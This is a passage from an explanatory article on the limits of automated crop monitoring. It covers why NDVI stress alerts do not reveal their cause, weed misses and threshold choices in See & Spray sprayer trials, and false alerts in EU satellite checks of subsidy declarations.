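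There are also far more crop diseases than most classifiers can identify. PlantVillage covers 26, while *AgroBench* (Shinoda, Inoue and colleagues, 2025), an expert-labelled test, has 682 disease categories across 203 crops. A classifier trained only on PlantVillage has no category for most of these, as with the combine harvester in the earlier example.

### Why a "stress" alert does not name a cause

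Drones and satellites usually photograph whole patches of crop instead of single leaves. Software often summarises each pixel with a vegetation index, a number calculated from the light that the ground reflects. The most common one, NDVI, compares near-infrared light with red:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

A dense, healthy crop might reflect 50% of near-infrared light and 5% of red, which gives an NDVI of 0.82. If caterpillars then strip half the ground bare, and the soil reflects 30% of near-infrared and 20% of red, the field as a whole reflects 40% and 12.5%, and its NDVI falls to 0.52. A second field, where a nitrogen shortage has turned the whole crop pale, might reflect 48% and 15%, which also gives an NDVI of 0.52.

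Drought can have the same effect, because wilted and curled leaves expose more soil. Disease can too, by killing parts of the leaves. An alert for "crop stress" may therefore be correct in all four cases, but it doesn't show the cause, so a farmer who responds to every alert with fertiliser will waste money in three of the four.

Other information can narrow down the cause.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Typical timing | How to check |
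|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | Sandy or shallow soil, or ground that the irrigation misses | Worsens in dry weather and may ease after rain | Rainfall and irrigation records, soil moisture |
| Nitrogen shortage | Stripes left by a fertiliser spreader, or areas of poor soil | Develops gradually, with older leaves turning pale first | Fertiliser records, soil or leaf test |
| Disease | Patches that grow outwards, often in damp places | Often follows wet weather | Visit, laboratory test of affected leaves |
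| Pests | Often starts at a field edge or in scattered patches | Can appear within days | Visit, insect traps |

These signs overlap. Dry soil also makes it harder for roots to take up nitrogen, so one patch can lack both water and nitrogen. Plants that are short of water evaporate less and become warmer, which a thermal camera can detect, but a disease that damages the roots can warm them in the same way.

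One distinctive sign can be strong evidence of what caused an alert. Suppose that 40% of past alerts in an area came from drought, 30% from nitrogen shortage, 20% from disease and 10% from pests. A new alert shows straight stripes as wide as the farm's fertiliser spreader. If such stripes appear in 40% of nitrogen cases and 2% of the others, the probability of a nitrogen shortage rises from 30% to about 90%. The farmer could reasonably check the spreader before paying for a laboratory test.

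When the pattern is unclear, someone has to visit the field. Comparing leaves from the affected patch with leaves from a healthy part helps, because a low nitrogen reading in the patch is stronger evidence of a deficiency if the healthy plants have a higher one. Recording the confirmed cause of each alert also gives the farm its own figures for the next calculation.

### Missed weeds and needless spraying

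A spot sprayer uses cameras to find weeds and opens its nozzles only near them. Before the crop comes up, it can spray every green plant. Afterward it has to tell weeds from the crop, a harder task that researchers call green-on-green detection, according to *Precision Robotic Spot-Spraying* (2024).

The most detailed figures on missed weeds come from trials of John Deere's See & Spray system in five American states in 2022. Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial sprayer efficiency for application success on targeted weeds*, marked nearly 8,000 weeds with stakes, added blue dye to the herbicide, and checked each weed for dye after the sprayer had passed. The table gives their estimates for plants of the pigweed family, 2.5 centimetres tall and wide, growing between soybean rows.

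| Sensitivity setting | Threshold in 2022 | Share of these weeds sprayed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.4 | 91.1% |
| Medium | 0.7 | 73.3% |
| Lowest | 0.9 | 53.2% |

Wider weeds were easier to hit, and yellow nutsedge, which has thin upright leaves, was the hardest. The figures overstate how many weeds the software detected, because spray aimed at one weed often reached its neighbours. Deere has updated the system since 2022, so newer versions may miss fewer weeds.

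Deere and its subsidiary Blue River Technology paid for these trials, and three of the twelve authors worked for Blue River. However, the companies had little reason to exaggerate the number of misses.

Weeds that are missed can produce seed and increase weed numbers in later years. *Weed Population Impacts Using Targeted Herbicide Applications with See & Spray™* (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2025) reports on soybean plots in Arkansas that received the same treatments for three years. At the lowest sensitivity, the number of weeds per hectare rose from 867 to 2,870 and then to 11,300. Plots sprayed all over or at the highest sensitivity showed no significant increase. Jason Norsworthy told the Arkansas Agricultural Experiment Station, in *Precision Agriculture Research Measures Effectiveness of See & Spray Technology*, that pigweeds missed by the first spraying survived the second and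 produced seed.

The lowest sensitivity setting saved money at first. Spraying whole plots after the crop came up cost about $227 per hectare, compared with $141 at the highest sensitivity and $119 at the lowest. Plots at the lowest setting also yielded 6% more soybeans than those sprayed all over, possibly because the crop received less herbicide. The trial covered only one site, and seeds may have spread between neighbouring plots. Blue River paid for part of this work too.

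Neither trial measured how often the sprayer treated ground without weeds, but it may have done so often in the Arkansas trial. In the first year there were about 1,500 weeds per hectare at the first spraying, so treating one square metre around each would have covered 15% of the ground. At the highest sensitivity, the first spraying covered an average of 58% of the ground over the three years. Some of the difference comes from wide nozzles and higher weed numbers in later years, so it is not a measure of false alerts.

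Wageningen Plant Research found that the WEED-IT sensor detected newly emerged crop plants poorly and could no longer find weeds once the crop's leaves had almost covered the ground. A sprayer may therefore work well for only part of the season.

AHRI's *Focus on the weeds spray everything else* describes software that learns to recognise the crop and treats every other plant as a weed. This avoids the need for pictures of every weed, but the sprayer will hit any crop plant that the software fails to recognise. The better networks had 84% precision and 87% recall on pictures. The test did not involve spraying a field, so it does not show how much herbicide would be wasted.

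### Setting the sprayer's threshold

Suppose a needless spray costs 1 unit and a missed weed costs 9. To minimize expected cost, the sprayer should treat any spot where the probability of a weed is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1.

The 2022 thresholds were all much higher than 0.1. If the scores were accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.9 would make sense only if a needless spray were nine times as bad as a missed weed. The scores may not be accurate probabilities, but the results also suggest that the thresholds were too high. For every 100 small pigweeds, the lowest setting missed about 38 more than the highest. If a missed weed counts as 9 units and a needless spray as 1, the lowest setting would have to prevent about 340 needless sprays to make up for those extra misses.

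Some farmers may prefer low sensitivity. The Soybean Research & Information Network's *Targeted spray technology tradeoffs and patterns* describes trials that used the lowest sensitivity to save as much herbicide as possible, accepting the risk of missing weeds. This risk is easier to justify where the remaining weeds are few and slow-growing.

Farmers cannot set the threshold directly, because the See & Spray display shows only a scale from lowest to highest and the threshold behind each setting can change. Avent and colleagues suggest letting the farmer enter a weed size instead. The software would then choose a threshold that gave at least a 90% chance of spraying a weed of that size.

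Limits on herbicide use can raise or lower the best threshold. The label of glufosinate, a common weedkiller, requires a wait of at least five days between sprayings in soybeans and ten in cotton, and advisers generally recommend 14 days. Palmer amaranth, a kind of pigweed, can grow 29 centimetres in a week, and glufosinate works poorly on weeds taller than about 8 centimetres, so a small plant missed today may be too big to kill by the next spraying. If this increases the harm of a miss from 9 units to 19, the threshold falls to 0.05.

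A limit on the total amount of herbicide raises the threshold for spraying. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 spots have a weed probability above 0.1, but the farmer has only enough herbicide for 250. Treating the 250 most likely spots prevents the most damage, so the threshold rises to the probability of the 250th spot, perhaps 0.3. The farmer then needs another way to deal with weeds in the other 150 spots, such as hoeing.

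Rules that reward lower herbicide use don't necessarily favour the lowest sensitivity. The US Environmental Protection Agency gives points for measures that protect endangered species from herbicides. In the Arkansas trial, the highest and lowest sensitivity settings each saved enough herbicide to earn two points.

### Satellite checks on farm subsidies

The European Union pays farmers subsidies that depend partly on what they grow and how they manage the land. Farmers mark their fields on a digital map and declare how they use each one. Inspectors can visit only a small fraction of the fields, so since 2023 member states have also had to run an Area Monitoring System, which checks the declarations against satellite images throughout the season.

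Most of the images come from the EU's Sentinel satellites. Sentinel-2 records visible and infrared light in pixels as small as ten metres, while Sentinel-1 uses radar, which works through cloud. Software tracks each field's measurements over the year and compares them with the pattern expected for the declared use. Winter wheat turns green early and ripens in summer, while maize turns green later. Mowing a meadow makes its vegetation index drop suddenly and recover as the grass grows back.

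The result is often shown as a traffic light. Green means that the images match the declaration, red that they contradict it, and yellow that they are inconclusive. Small and narrow fields are often yellow. A strip 20 metres wide is only two pixels across, and both may include part of a neighbour's field. Clouds can also hide a meadow for the few days when mowing would be obvious, and radar does not always show the change clearly.

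If officials are unsure about a field, they can look at sharper images or ask the farmer for a geotagged photograph, taken with a phone app that records the place, time and usually the direction of the camera. A photograph can confirm that a field is growing maize. Proving that a meadow was mown is harder, because the photograph must be taken soon enough after mowing to show cut grass. If the photograph is inconclusive, an inspector can visit. Farmers can also correct an honest mistake in their declaration after a warning.

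These checks are important because most farmers follow the rules, so even a low error rate can produce many false alerts. Suppose that 97,000 of 100,000 meadows were mown as required. The software misses the mowing in 4% of these, which produces 3,880 false alerts, and correctly reports 2,700 of the 3,000 unmown meadows. Only 41% of its alerts are correct. If photographs clear 90% of the falsely reported meadows, 388 false alerts remain and 87% of the remaining alerts are correct. Inspectors then have about 3,100 meadows to visit instead of 6,580. But farmers would still be paid for the 300 unmown meadows that the software missed, because nobody asked for photographs of them.

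Member states must assess the quality of their monitoring every year. They take a sample of fields, establish what was there from detailed pictures or visits, and compare this with the system's output. To be useful to farmers and taxpayers, the results need to separate wrongly refused payments from wrongly approved ones, since a single error rate could hide many of either. They also need to show how many fields the system left undecided, because a system can avoid errors by sending every difficult field to an inspector.

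In a paper published by the Council of the EU, 17 member states, including France, Poland and Sweden, asked the European Commission to revise its 2023 guideline for the assessments and to reduce what they called "the disproportionate control burden". Their complaint is about the work involved and does not show how often the satellite checks are wrong. Smaller samples would reduce that work but make rare errors harder to measure.
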